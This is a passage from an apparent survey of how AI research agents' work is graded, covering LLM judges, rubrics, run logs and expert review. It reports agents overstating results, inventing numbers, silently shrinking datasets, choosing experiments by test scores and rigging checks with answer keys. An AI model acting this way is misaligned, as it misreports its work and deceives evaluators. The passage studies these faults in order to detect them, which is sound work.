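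The agents in PaperBench were weak in this way. The best agent in the main test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 21.0% overall but only 0.7% on result matches, by the judge's grades. With a score that low, the judge can have given almost no false passes, so its error rates on that work must have differed from those in the example. JudgeEval can't be used to find those rates, because its replications were of a different kind.

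### Judges in 2026

More recent tests use more examples and stronger models. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, collected 2,458 pairs, each made up of a model's output and a yes-or-no criterion. About two thirds came from research reports that models wrote from online sources, and the rest from records of coding agents at work. Two groups of people labelled every pair independently and resolved disagreements by rechecking the evidence.

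The team scored 18 judges by balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, on which random guessing scores 50%. The best judge of research reports, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, reached 94.7%, and the best judge of coding records, GPT-5.4, reached 89.4%. Measured against the final labels, the human annotators averaged 94.5% on reports and 90.5% on coding records. The best judges were therefore about as accurate as trained annotators on this task, even though the comparison favours the humans, whose own answers became the final labels wherever the two groups agreed.

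The coding records were harder to grade, partly because of their length. They averaged 49,400 tokens, seven times as long as the reports, and the relevant evidence could be spread over many failed attempts and repairs. Judges repeatedly accepted partial evidence as fully satisfying a criterion or added requirements that weren't in it. In one simplified example, a criterion required an assistant not to reveal its hidden instructions. The assistant refused to disclose a password-like key but cited the hidden rule as its reason, and the judge passed it because it had refused.

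Peng and colleagues first removed about 6% of the original criteria because they were ambiguous or impossible to verify. Accuracy would probably be lower with an unedited rubric.

*SkillForgeBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that follow written procedures, reports even better agreement. Its judge matched human graders on 96% of 941 decisions about Claude Opus 4.8's work. Two runs of the judge disagreed on 3.3% of decisions, and each disagreed with the humans on about 3.5%, so a second human check would find little more disagreement than running the judge again.

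Agreement falls when the judge has to assess a research report as a whole. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), an LLM judge and human experts chose the better of two AI-written reports. The judge agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time, and two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. The study used only ten pairs of reports, and the 95% confidence interval for the judge runs from 54% to 80%. But the low agreement between experts suggests that choosing the better report was hard, which a better judge could not change.

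### Splitting the rubric or grading it whole

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, compared five ways of prompting a judge to grade persuasive essays, biology answers, agents' work on biology tasks and responses to harmful requests. Giving the judge the whole rubric in a single prompt worked best, cutting the average error by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with baseline graders. Splitting the rubric into separate criteria consistently did worse than simpler methods, contrary to the assumption behind PaperBench's design that many small decisions are more reliable than one large one.

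The disagreement probably comes from differences in the material being graded. An essay fits easily into one prompt, and the expert's reference label is a single number that may reflect an overall impression. A PaperBench submission can be too long for one prompt, and its score is a sum of small decisions.

Peng and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They tested giving a judge several criteria in one call, which saves money because the judge reads the output only once. For research reports, this had a small effect on accuracy, sometimes raising it and sometimes lowering it. For the much longer coding records, every judge they tested became less accurate with four or five criteria per call, often by ten points or more.

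Starace and colleagues tried a compromise, in which the judge gave each whole branch below a certain depth of the tree one score between 0 and 1. On one submission, this cut the cost to a tenth and gave nearly the same total, but they also saw cases where it worked badly. Grading one criterion at a time still looks safer for long records. For short reports, the single prompt is worth trying first.

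### Rubrics written by models

A PaperBench rubric takes weeks to write, so evaluators would like models to do it. Starace and colleagues found that early-2025 models were good at summarising papers but struggled to produce a reliable rubric from start to finish. Checking a model-written rubric is also slow, because the reviewer has to understand the paper well enough to notice what the rubric omits.

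The best figures on what models leave out of rubrics come from *FinAutoRubric* (2026), which compares model-written rubrics with expert ones on three finance benchmarks. Its system produced a matching criterion with the expert's expected value for 60.8%, 40.7% and 80.8% of the expert criteria. Competing systems named most of the right topics but left out the values. A judge using such a rubric could be asked to check a company's profit margin without being given the correct figure, and would have to work it out itself.

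On the benchmark with the 40.7% figure, a model could write a sensible rubric and still get a low match, because the expert rubrics list many facts that the question never asked for.

Consistency is easier to achieve than correctness. Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi found in *Learning to Judge* that models can write understandable criteria suited to a task, and that the same model can apply them reliably. But a model that misunderstands a method could write that mistake into the rubric and then grade by it consistently.

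In *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation* (2026), GPT-5.4 drafted rubrics from the original papers, and the researchers checked and corrected them. GPT-5.4 was also the judge, so the human check was the main protection against errors it might make in both drafting and judging. Reviewers are better at spotting a wrong criterion than at noticing a missing one, so it might help them to list the paper's essential points before reading the draft rubric.

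### Judges that use tools

PaperBench's judge reads only the material it is given. According to *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a judge that takes several steps and gathers its own evidence should do better when the evidence lies outside the text, such as in a database the agent claims to have changed, or when the verdict depends on facts the judge model doesn't know.

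Extra steps alone don't seem to help much. *AblationBench* (Abramovich and Chechik, 2025) compared the two designs on plans for ablations, experiments that remove or change one part of a method to see how much it contributes. The judge had to decide whether an ablation in a model's plan was the same in substance as one carried out in the original paper or requested by a reviewer. People labelled 123 plans as a reference.

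| Judge model | F1, single prompt | F1, multi-step agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| o3-mini | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Majority vote of three models | 0.79 | 0.76 |

The single prompt was better for three of the five models and for the majority vote. We can learn little from this about the value of new evidence, though, because the prompt already contained everything needed for the decision, and the agents' tools could only create and edit files and submit the answer in the right format.

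The comparison by You and colleagues has a similar limit, because the judges used different underlying models and the scores therefore don't isolate the effect of the tools. They collected scores for five tool-using or multi-step judges and three ordinary judges trained to reason, on three benchmarks where a judge picks the better of two fixed responses. On RM-Bench, one of the five, the tool-using TIR-Judge, scored 83.7%, compared with 73.9% for the best ordinary judge. The other four scored between 50.2% and 66.9%, below all three ordinary judges. On JudgeBench, TIR-Judge scored 66.7% and the best ordinary judge 67.7%.

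The main reason to give a judge tools is to let it find information missing from its prompt, and none of these benchmarks required that. In scientific grading, the most useful tool is probably one that runs the agent's code. PaperBench gets some of this benefit by running the script before the judge starts. The judge can't run follow-up tests, but this also avoids some of the new kinds of error that You and colleagues warn about, such as running the wrong test or misreading a search result.

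### How settings change the error rates

A judge's error rates depend on its prompt as well as its model. Peng and colleagues compared their usual prompt with a strict one that required explicit and complete evidence for each criterion. On coding records, the strict prompt raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by 11.8 points but lowered the score of Kimi K2.6, a stronger judge, by 9.2 points. An evaluator who switches models therefore has to test the prompt again.

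The effect of repeating a judgment also depends on how the evaluator combines the answers. When Peng and colleagues took a majority vote over several readings by the same judge, accuracy improved over the first three to five votes and then changed little. Voting removes random errors, but it can't correct a mistake the judge makes nearly every time.

Dong used a more aggressive rule that flagged a program if any reading produced even one serious objection. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the programs, which were short and in Python. Of these, 110 were defective, meaning that they passed the tests the model had seen but failed hidden ones, and 150 passed both sets. The auditor, GPT-5.6 Terra, did not see the hidden tests.

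One reading caught 10.7% of the defective programs on average, and eight readings together caught 30.0%, with a 95% confidence interval from 20.0% to 40.7%. The price was that the eight readings also flagged 16.0% of the correct programs. If every reading had an independent 10.7% chance of catching each defect, eight readings would catch

1 − (1 − 0.107)⁸ = 60%

The actual figure was half that, because the readings tended to catch and miss the same defects. Some of the misses may have been unavoidable. Three different models all failed to flag 57 defective programs, and two models that reviewed those programs judged that for 44 of them, the task description didn't settle what the hidden tests required.

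The wording of the task made a bigger difference. In another experiment, the auditor read 81 defective and 150 correct programs from SciCode, where each program solves one step of a research problem. The first prompt presented the whole problem as the task. Over eight readings, the auditor flagged 87.7% of the defective programs, but also 68.7% of the correct ones. Some of its objections were that a single step did not solve the whole problem. Dong then reworded the task to name the step and marked the rest as background. With this prompt, the auditor flagged 72.8% of the defective programs and 36.0% of the correct ones.

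With the rewording, the judge raised 49 fewer false alarms but caught 12 fewer defective programs. Most evaluators would accept that trade, although one who worried more about missed faults than wasted expert time might not. The drop in recall is also less certain than the drop in false alarms, because one of Dong's statistical tests did not rule out chance. Both rates depend on SciCode's tests, which have many defects, so some of the programs labelled defective may be correct.

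A single reading with the reworded task caught 61.7% of the defective programs and flagged 19.8% of the correct ones. The other seven readings added only 11 points of recall while raising the false-alarm rate by 16 points.

Dong also tested whether the auditor should come from a different company than the model that wrote the code, since models from the same company might share blind spots or favour each other's work. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the programs. The table compares Claude Sonnet 4.6, also from Anthropic, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra as auditors of the general Python programs after eight readings. It shows results counting only serious objections and results counting any objection, including minor advice.

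| Auditor | Objections counted | Defective programs flagged | Correct programs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Serious only | 30.0% | 16.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Any | 34.5% | 19.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Serious only | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Any | 59.1% | 34.0% |

If only objections serious enough to block the code are counted, Claude Sonnet 4.6 looks almost useless, since it flagged defective programs hardly more often than correct ones. If minor objections are counted too, it catches far more defects than GPT-5.6 Terra. It evidently detected many of the problems but rated them as minor. An evaluator who saw only the first count might conclude that models from the same company grade each other's work leniently, when the difference could lie in how each model applies the label "serious".

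The sampling settings also differed. Dong ran the Claude models at temperature 0, which makes a model's answers nearly identical each time, so their later readings added little. GPT-5.6 Terra did not accept a temperature setting, and its answers varied. The settings can't explain the whole gap, because by the stricter count it was already 10 points after one reading. On the scientific programs, Claude Haiku 4.5 audited its own work, and its recall was 47 points below GPT-5.6 Terra's with either wording of the task. But it also raised fewer false alarms, and Dong did not compare any two auditors at the same false alarm rate. The experiments therefore don't show whether an auditor from another company is better at finding faults or just more likely to object.

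## What the judge needs to see: the report, the run record or a rerun

An LLM judge that reads only the report sees the experiment as the agent chose to describe it. In the leaf experiment, both averages in the report are correct, but even a careful judge could not tell from the report that the agent had tried six strengths of label smoothing on the test photographs, because only the log contains the other five attempts.

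Reports can also be too favourable. Epoch AI, a research group, asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and that the models' write-ups overstated their results. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation of an older research agent, Sakana's AI Scientist, in which four of seven manuscripts contained wrong or invented numbers. Number tracing can catch many such errors, but it can't catch a fault that leaves every number in the report true.

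### Faults that leave every number true

The table gives five such faults, with an example of each from the leaf photographs.

| Fault | Example | Where the run record reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Data leakage (information from the test data reaches the training) | Two photographs of one leaf, the first in the training set and the second in the test set | The code that divides the photographs, read alongside the file names |
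| Selective reporting | The best of six settings, chosen on the test photographs | The log entries for the other five |
| Convenient metric | Overall accuracy, when the task was to find diseased leaves | The task instructions and the full output of the evaluation |
| Easy benchmark | Studio photographs, when the laboratory works with photographs from the field | The list of available datasets and the agent's notes on its choice |
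| Undisclosed change to the data | 4,000 training photographs instead of 16,000 | The code that loads the data and the counts in the log |

Overall accuracy can be misleading here, as it can for a judge. If most leaves are healthy, a classifier can score well without finding any disease.

The run record is better evidence for some of these faults than for others. Six log entries are good proof of six attempts. Whether studio photographs are too easy is partly a matter of opinion, and the log may not contain the agent's reasons for using them. Trattner (2026), in *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, proposes that researchers who use AI keep a short record of the choices it shaped, so that others can check them. Evaluators could ask an agent for a similar record, although the agent would write it, as it writes the report.

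### Traps for two research agents

*The more you automate, the less you see* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2026) tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, for the first four faults in the table. Both systems can turn a research question into a finished paper. The researchers invented a task that the models could not have seen in training. Each example is a row of coloured symbols, which a hidden rule accepts or rejects. A rule might accept a row only if it has exactly three triangles, its fourth symbol is red and its number of squares is even. Because the researchers controlled the rules and the data, they could set a separate trap for each fault.

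To detect leakage, the team gave 20% or 30% of the test examples the wrong label. A program that had learned the rule perfectly would score about 80% or 70%. A much higher score would mean the agent had used the test labels or changed the test. Neither system clearly used the labels, but both often cut the dataset down or generated new data without disclosing this in their papers. In two runs with a ceiling of 80%, The AI Scientist v2 reported a test accuracy of 100%.

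For the benchmark trap, each system had to choose four datasets from a list of 20 that varied in difficulty. When the list included the best known score on each dataset, The AI Scientist v2 favoured the easy ones. Without those scores, it chose about evenly across the levels of difficulty. More than 80% of Agent Laboratory's choices were the first four datasets on the list, whatever their difficulty.

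The order in which the instructions listed metrics also affected which one Agent Laboratory reported. Luo and colleagues offered two equally valid measures of accuracy, one giving more weight to rows with many shapes and the other to rows with many colours. When the shape measure came first, Agent Laboratory reported only that one, even if the colour measure gave a better result. The AI Scientist v2 usually reported both, but in a substantial share of runs it ignored them and used something else. Luo and colleagues found no clear evidence that either system picked metrics to flatter its results, so a judge that looks only for flattering choices would miss some bad choices of metric.

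The clearest fault was selective reporting. Each system has a component that compares several finished experiments and picks one to develop or report. It should choose by the scores on training and validation data, which researchers set aside for this purpose, and leave the test data for a single final evaluation. The team gave the component five experiments, then the same five with the test scores reversed, so that the best experiment had the worst test score. Agent Laboratory's component picked the best experiment 78.5% of the time before the reversal and 43.5% after it. The AI Scientist v2's component picked the worst experiment nearly half the time after the reversal.

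This happened because both systems give the component the test scores. This was also the main fault in the leaf experiment, but here it is built into the software. The resulting papers would report a real test score from a real experiment, and only the logs and code would show the selection.

### The same auditor with and without the record

Luo and colleagues then measured how much the run record helps an LLM auditor. For each case, the auditor received the task, rules for detecting one particular fault, and either the paper alone or the paper with its logs and code. Half of the cases had the fault, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

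In the latest version of the study, which *PNAS* published in October 2026, the auditor looked for all five faults in the table. Its accuracy rose from 53.7% with the paper alone to 81.5% with the logs and code, and its F1 score rose from 0.42 to 0.81.

Those two figures are enough to estimate the error rates. When half the cases are faulty,

accuracy = (sensitivity + 1 − false alarm rate) / 2

F1 = 2 × sensitivity / (1 + sensitivity + false alarm rate)

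Based on the published accuracy and F1 scores, the auditor caught about 79% of the faulty cases and flagged about 16% of the sound ones when it had the full record. With the paper alone, it caught about 34% and flagged about 26%. All four figures are estimates because the published scores are rounded averages.

The first version of the study, from September 2025, had lower scores. It covered four faults, with 200 cases for each, and the auditor was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small model that is now old. Adding the run record raised accuracy from 51.4% to 74.0%, and the error rates for each fault show where it helped most.

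| Fault (2025 version) | Sensitivity, paper alone | Sensitivity, with logs and code | False alarm rate, paper alone | False alarm rate, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy benchmark | 67% | 87% | 52% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 47% | 83% | 56% | 22% |
| Convenient metric | 42% | 76% | 44% | 29% |
| Selective reporting | 32% | 67% | 25% | 27% |
| All four | 47.0% | 78.3% | 44.3% | 30.0% |

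For data leakage, the record raised sensitivity and cut false alarms by more than half, which makes sense because the code usually shows whether test data entered the training. False alarms about easy benchmarks remained common, at 42%, probably because the right benchmark is harder to define. For selective reporting, the record doubled sensitivity but did not reduce false alarms. The auditor still missed a third of these cases, although it had the logs of the discarded experiments.

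Leakage and metric misuse did not occur often enough on their own, so the team planted cases of both. To create leakage, for example, it rewrote an agent's code so that the training set included the test set, and changed the logs to match. An auditor may find such an edit easier to spot than a subtle mistake an agent makes by itself, such as the two photographs of one leaf.

The auditor also knew which fault to look for. Luo and colleagues warn that it is not a general scientific auditor and may miss faults that its rules don't describe. An evaluator who wanted to cover all five faults would have to run five checks on every submission, and their false alarms would add up. If each check wrongly flagged 16% of sound submissions, independently of the others, then

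1 − (1 − 0.16)⁵ = 58%

of sound submissions would receive at least one false flag. The real figure would probably be lower, since checks by the same model tend to object to the same submissions, but it would still be well above 16%.

### How many of the flags are right

An accuracy of 74% or 81.5% on a half-faulty test set says little about how far to trust a flag on real work. That also depends on the base rate, the share of submissions that have the fault. The share of flags that are right is

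base rate × sensitivity / (base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × false alarm rate)

Suppose 1,000 submissions arrive and 50 of them (5%) have a fault. At the error rates from the 2025 version of the study, the auditor would catch 39 of the 50, but it would also flag 285 (30%) of the 950 sound submissions. Only 39 of its 324 flags, or about 12%, would be correct. Of the 676 submissions it left unflagged, 11 (about 1.6%) would be faulty.

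An evaluator who rejected every flagged submission would throw away seven sound experiments for each faulty one. But evaluators can still use flags to choose cases for experts, who will find a fault in about one in eight flagged submissions, compared with one in 20 submissions read at random.

The 5% in this example is an assumption, and agents' work may be much worse. Yu and colleagues' audit found shortcuts in 17 of 30 runs. *Into the Unknown* found integrity defects in 114 of 135 AI-generated papers (84%), according to EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026). The next table applies both sets of error rates to three base rates. The middle row matches the mix of cases in the auditor's own test.

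| Submissions with a fault | Flags that are right (2025 rates) | Unflagged work that is faulty (2025 rates) | Flags that are right (2026 estimates) | Unflagged work that is faulty (2026 estimates) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12% | 1.6% | 21% | 1.3% |
| 50% | 72% | 24% | 83% | 20% |
| 84% | 93% | 63% | 96% | 58% |

When faults are rare, most flags are wrong and nearly all unflagged work is sound. When faults are as common as in the Carnegie Mellon study, nearly every flag is right, but more than half of the unflagged work is faulty. The better auditor of 2026 improves every figure in the table, but the base rate of faults affects them much more. An evaluator therefore needs at least a rough estimate of the base rate before deciding whether to recheck flagged or unflagged submissions.

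The bottom row is only an illustration, because the "integrity defects" in the Carnegie Mellon study may include faults that the auditor had no rules for. The auditor's error rates on those faults could be quite different.

### Reviewers that can calculate

A text-only judge misses some simple arithmetic errors. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) inserted 357 errors into 30 recent papers, half from astrophysics and half from machine learning, and compared 12 AI reviewers. The errors ranged from a changed decimal place to percentages that add up to more than 100. One comparison isolates the value of tools fairly well. The team gave Claude Opus 4.7 the same long prompt as an ordinary language model and inside Claude Code, an agent that can write and run programs and fetch papers.

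| Errors in the astrophysics papers | Found without tools | Found with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical | 79.1% | 91.1% |
| Mathematical | 55.0% | 71.4% |
| Citations | 20.9% | 26.7% |
| General | 58.1% | 55.6% |
| All | 53.3% | 61.0% |

The gains were largest for the types of error that a program can check for. Their sizes are uncertain because, with 15 papers, the 95% confidence intervals for each type of error extend roughly 8 to 18 points either side. The choice of model mattered more than the tools. With the same prompt and no tools, GPT-5.5 found 61.3% of the errors, about as many as Claude Code, while Gemini 3.1 Pro found 37.3%.

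Claude Code checked whether the papers were consistent and correct as written, without rerunning the research. The inserted errors were all in the text, so a good enough reader could in principle find them. That probably explains why Claude Opus 4.7 found more than half of them without tools, while the auditor in Luo and colleagues' study found only about a third of the faults it was tested on from the paper alone. A test on inserted text errors can make a text-only judge look much better than it would be at finding a discarded experiment.

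### Running the criticism

*A Society of AI Scientists*, a November 2026 preprint by Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues, reports the largest test of agents reviewing other agents. Maier (2026) describes its results in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*. For twelve weeks, 936 agents run by 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies and reviewed one another's work. Most of the studies trained or tested small language models, so other agents could check the results by running code. In the final week, one laboratory founded a journal, which handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65 in model fees, or under four cents each.

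Some of the journal's referees read only the text of a submission. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but they also raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. With so few drafts, the difference between 11 and 10 is no evidence that the referees could tell the broken versions from the corrected ones.

The corrected drafts disclosed the limitation, and the referees based their objections on that disclosure. The journal's editor, also an agent, concluded that text-only referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one". Some of the ten repeated objections may have been valid, because a weakness can undermine a report's conclusion even when the report discloses it. But an agent has little reason to disclose a weakness if doing so draws the same objection as hiding it.

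Text-only reviewers can also accept papers about experiments that were never run. In BadScientist, an adversarial study cited by Liu and colleagues, agents wrote such papers, and LLM reviewers accepted up to 82% of them. Some reviewers noted concerns about integrity but still gave scores high enough for acceptance.

In *A Society of AI Scientists*, two Gemini models compared 202 of the agents' studies with matched human preprints and rated the agents' work about two points higher, out of ten, for experimental rigour. The models read only the text, so their ratings are better evidence that the agents described careful experiments than that they carried them out.

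A judge can find some faults in reasoning from the report's text alone, though. Of 552 abstracts that reported null results, 68% treated a result that was not statistically significant as proof that there was no effect. That inference is wrong because a small experiment can easily miss a real effect.

A judge needs the code to find other faults. When an interruption in their credit stopped the referees, the editor read the code of three waiting submissions and found a serious problem in each within 15 minutes. In the first, a checking program looked up the answer key. In the second, the prompt gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover, and in the third, a script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor's warning, another agent audited its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into it, and withdrew it. Without the leak, accuracy fell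 from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

Removing the leak before rerunning the experiment showed how much of the result depended on the leak, whereas an unchanged rerun would have repeated both.

A guest editor did something similar on a larger scale. The editor turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the data supplied with the studies. Of the 156 criticisms the referees had called major, 77 (49%) overturned the study's headline conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones (20%). Treating every major criticism as fatal would have been wrong about half the time, and running only the major ones would have missed 24 of the 101 criticisms that overturned a conclusion.

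These percentages are rough because several criticisms can concern the same study, and a script can misrepresent the criticism it is meant to test. Many criticisms, such as that a benchmark is too easy or a question too trivial, can't be tested with a script.

In the leaf experiment, the judge would criticize the agent for using the test photographs to choose the strength of label smoothing. A script could test this criticism by setting aside some of the training photographs, using them to choose the strength, and then comparing the two versions once on the test set. The script should also restore the full 16,000 training photographs, because the agent's other undisclosed change was to cut them to 4,000.

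## Expert review and its own errors

Experts miss faults too, though evaluators usually treat their grades as correct. Experts disagree with each other most about importance and overall quality, for which evaluators have the least other evidence.

### What experts add

In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how much of an expert's opinion a rubric can capture. Ten scientists, nearly all from US national laboratories, proposed follow-ups to their own papers and listed the conditions that a good follow-up must meet. The team turned those conditions into rubrics, and a judge agent running GPT-6 Astra used them to grade follow-up papers by nine AI agents. For each original paper, the scientist who wrote it then read three of the AI papers in random order, without knowing which agent had written which. The table compares the scientists' criticisms with the judge's verdicts.

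| Question to the scientist | Criticisms | Rubric covers the point | Judge also agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the paper meet its goal? | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| What are its major weaknesses? | 133 | 125 | 104 |
| Is it near the standard of your own paper? | 73 | 55 | 35 |

On scientific quality, the automated grading matched fewer than half of the experts' criticisms (35 of 73). Lee and colleagues had not designed the rubrics to cover quality in general, so part of the gap consists of things the scientists had not thought to list in advance. The perfect score in the first row is little evidence of whether the judge would recognise a success, because none of the agents' 135 papers met all of its scientist's conditions. The comparison also starts from the experts' criticisms, so it leaves out any fault the judge raised that an expert would have dismissed.

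A larger study had results more favorable to AI reviewers. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists grade 2,960 individual criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. A criticism counted as correct if the problem existed and the reviewer had stated it clearly. The best human reviewer of each paper was right 92% of the time and the weakest 79%. The three AI reviewers, all older models such as GPT-5.2, were right 82% to 86% of the time.

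The scientists rated the AI reviewers' correct criticisms as more significant, on average, than the best human reviewer's. But the AI reviewers could make only five criticisms per paper, while human reviews averaged about nine, and that limit probably kept minor points off the AI lists. When the AI reviewers were wrong, it was usually because they didn't know the subfield's conventions, lost track of long documents or exaggerated small problems. The case for using experts therefore depends more on their knowledge of how their own field works than on a general talent for finding important faults.

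### Two committees for the same papers

The best evidence on how consistently experts judge whole papers comes from NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. In 2014 and 2021, its organisers had two independent committees review the same papers, about a tenth of all submissions. Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the first experiment as programme chairs, describe it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), and Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues describe the second in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). In 2021, the organisers copied each chosen paper, recruited twice the usual number of reviewers, split them randomly between the copies and told none of them about the experiment.

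| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers reviewed twice | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither accepted (including withdrawn papers) | 101 | 580 |
| Share of decisions that differed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Share expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Share of acceptances that the other committee contradicted | 49% | 51% |

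The random figure is the disagreement between two committees that each accept a paper with probability p by chance:

2p(1 − p) = 2 × 0.227 × 0.773 = 35.1%

The committees did better than that, but about half of the accepted papers would have changed if the conference had run its review again. The two committees of 2021 made 401 acceptances in total, and 203 of those were for papers the other committee rejected. The disagreement rate was still only 23%, because most papers got two rejections.

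Committees could mark a decision as one that might go the other way, and the 2021 disagreement rate falls to 16.0% if these decisions count as agreement. For 24 papers, however, both committees were unanimous but reached opposite decisions. One committee chose 29 papers for special presentations and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. The correlation between the two committees' average scores rose only slightly, from 0.575 before the authors replied and the reviewers conferred to 0.586 afterwards.

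When Beygelzimer and colleagues showed each committee's chairs the other committee's reviews, 48% of the responses described the paper as borderline. In other cases the committees valued the contribution differently. The only clear errors were cases where one committee missed a flaw, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had found.

Cortes and Lawrence estimated how much of a score is personal opinion by splitting it into three parts:

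score = quality all reviewers see + reviewer's general severity + reviewer's own view of the paper

Cortes and Lawrence estimated that the variance in scores was 1.28 for judgements of quality that reviewers shared, 0.24 for reviewer severity and 1.27 for individual opinion. About half of the variation left after correcting for severity was opinion that other reviewers did not share. They also looked up the papers' citations seven years later. Scores had no detectable correlation with citations among accepted papers, but rejected papers with higher scores tended to have more citations. Although citations measure influence better than soundness, the pattern suggests that reviewers can recognise weak papers but can't reliably rank good ones.

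A conference decision combines judgments of soundness, novelty and interest, and only a limited number of papers can be accepted. Experts agree more often on narrower questions. In the study by Kim and colleagues, a second scientist independently graded 908 of the criticisms. The two scientists agreed 86% of the time on whether a criticism was correct, but only 60% on how significant it was. Part of that difference is because significance had three levels and correctness only two.

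Experts who write free-form reviews also notice different things. Kim and colleagues estimate that one human reviewer raises only about 26% of another's criticisms. If one expert doesn't mention a fault, that is therefore weak evidence that the submission doesn't have it. Asking the expert to grade every criterion in a rubric gives stronger evidence.

### Organising the review

The evaluator first has to find reviewers with the right expertise. For the leaf experiment, a machine-learning researcher could judge whether the comparison was fair and a plant pathologist whether the result was useful, but perhaps neither could do both. Large conferences use matching software to assign reviewers, and Kirgis and colleagues argue that the growth in submissions has left many papers with inexperienced or non-expert reviewers. Kim and colleagues included a paper only if they had a scientist from its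 subfield. Their scientists spent 469 hours on 109 assessments, about 4.3 hours each, grading existing criticisms rather than looking for faults themselves.

Where possible, evaluators should keep experts from knowing that an agent did the work. *The impact of text topic and assumed human vs. AI authorship* reports that participants rated the same texts lower in quality when they were labelled as ChatGPT's. Haverals (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, found a similar effect with 556 people who compared passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau with GPT-4's versions. They favoured whichever passage was labelled "human" by 13.7 percentage points, although some of the labels were false. Neither experiment used scientific work, which experts can judge on more than style, so the bias there could be smaller.

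LLM judges are biased about authorship. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) reports that every AI reviewer in the study rated a paper lower when the only difference was a statement that AI had done all the work. Removing the statement would not make such judges neutral, because they can detect AI-style writing without it. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026), human reviewers gave AI-written and human-written research proposals about the same average score, roughly 3.5. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the AI-written ones 4.47 and the human-written ones 3.59, and ChatGPT showed a similar gap. The study attributes this gap to a preference for AI-style writing.

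Human readers seem less able to recognise that style. In *Confidence without consensus?*, eight urologists correctly identified AI-written abstracts only 49.3% of the time. But abstracts are short, and an expert who reads an agent's logs can tell at once what produced them. An expert could therefore grade the report blind before anyone opens the run record. Evaluators can also hide which agent wrote each submission, as Lee and colleagues did.

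The experts then grade separately, using the same rubric. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to evaluating such agents, recommends that experts write the categories themselves and apply them independently to new cases, because their disagreements reveal missing rules and conflicting interpretations. If they confer first, the evaluator doesn't see those disagreements.

Rubrics written by experts still need checking. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) compared the weights in 48 expert-written rubrics with a five-member panel's opinion of which criteria were necessary. In ten of the rubrics, the criteria the panel considered more necessary tended to carry less weight. In the leaf experiment, an agent graded with such a rubric could earn more credit for a tidy results table than for keeping training and test photographs apart.

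The last step is adjudication. In *APTER* (2026), a method for training models with expert-based rubrics, experts examine cases where an expert and the judge disagree and decide what went wrong. The work may be faulty, the judge may have made a mistake, the rubric for that task may be flawed, or the general criteria behind the rubric may need changing. Each problem needs a different fix, and an evaluator who always blamed the judge would end up training it to follow a bad rubric.

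The adjudicator should preferably be someone who has not graded the case. After NeurIPS chairs saw the other committee's reviews, they stood by their own committee's decision in 45% of responses and said the other committee had been right in only 7%. The organisers had responses for fewer than half of the disputed papers, but the gap is large enough to suggest that people rarely reverse their own decisions.

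Some disagreements, such as whether studio photographs are too easy a test for the leaf classifier, have no right answer. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, propose that graders mark every grade they consider reasonable instead of choosing one. They tested the idea on ratings of toxic online comments, with five commercial models as candidate judges. The usual method, which forces a single correct label on each comment, selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one their approach selected. The figure may not carry over to science, but there too a forced label can penalise a judge for giving an answer that a good expert might also have given.

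### Shadow evaluations

Kirgis and colleagues solved the matching problem by recruiting graders who had already spent months on the question the agents were given. The agents worked on the central questions of two papers that were not yet public, so the answers were neither online nor in the models' training data. One question was whether researchers can measure and adjust a language model's personality traits through its weights, and the other was how to automatically detect when a model that makes predictions from tables, such as TabPFN, becomes less accurate on new data.

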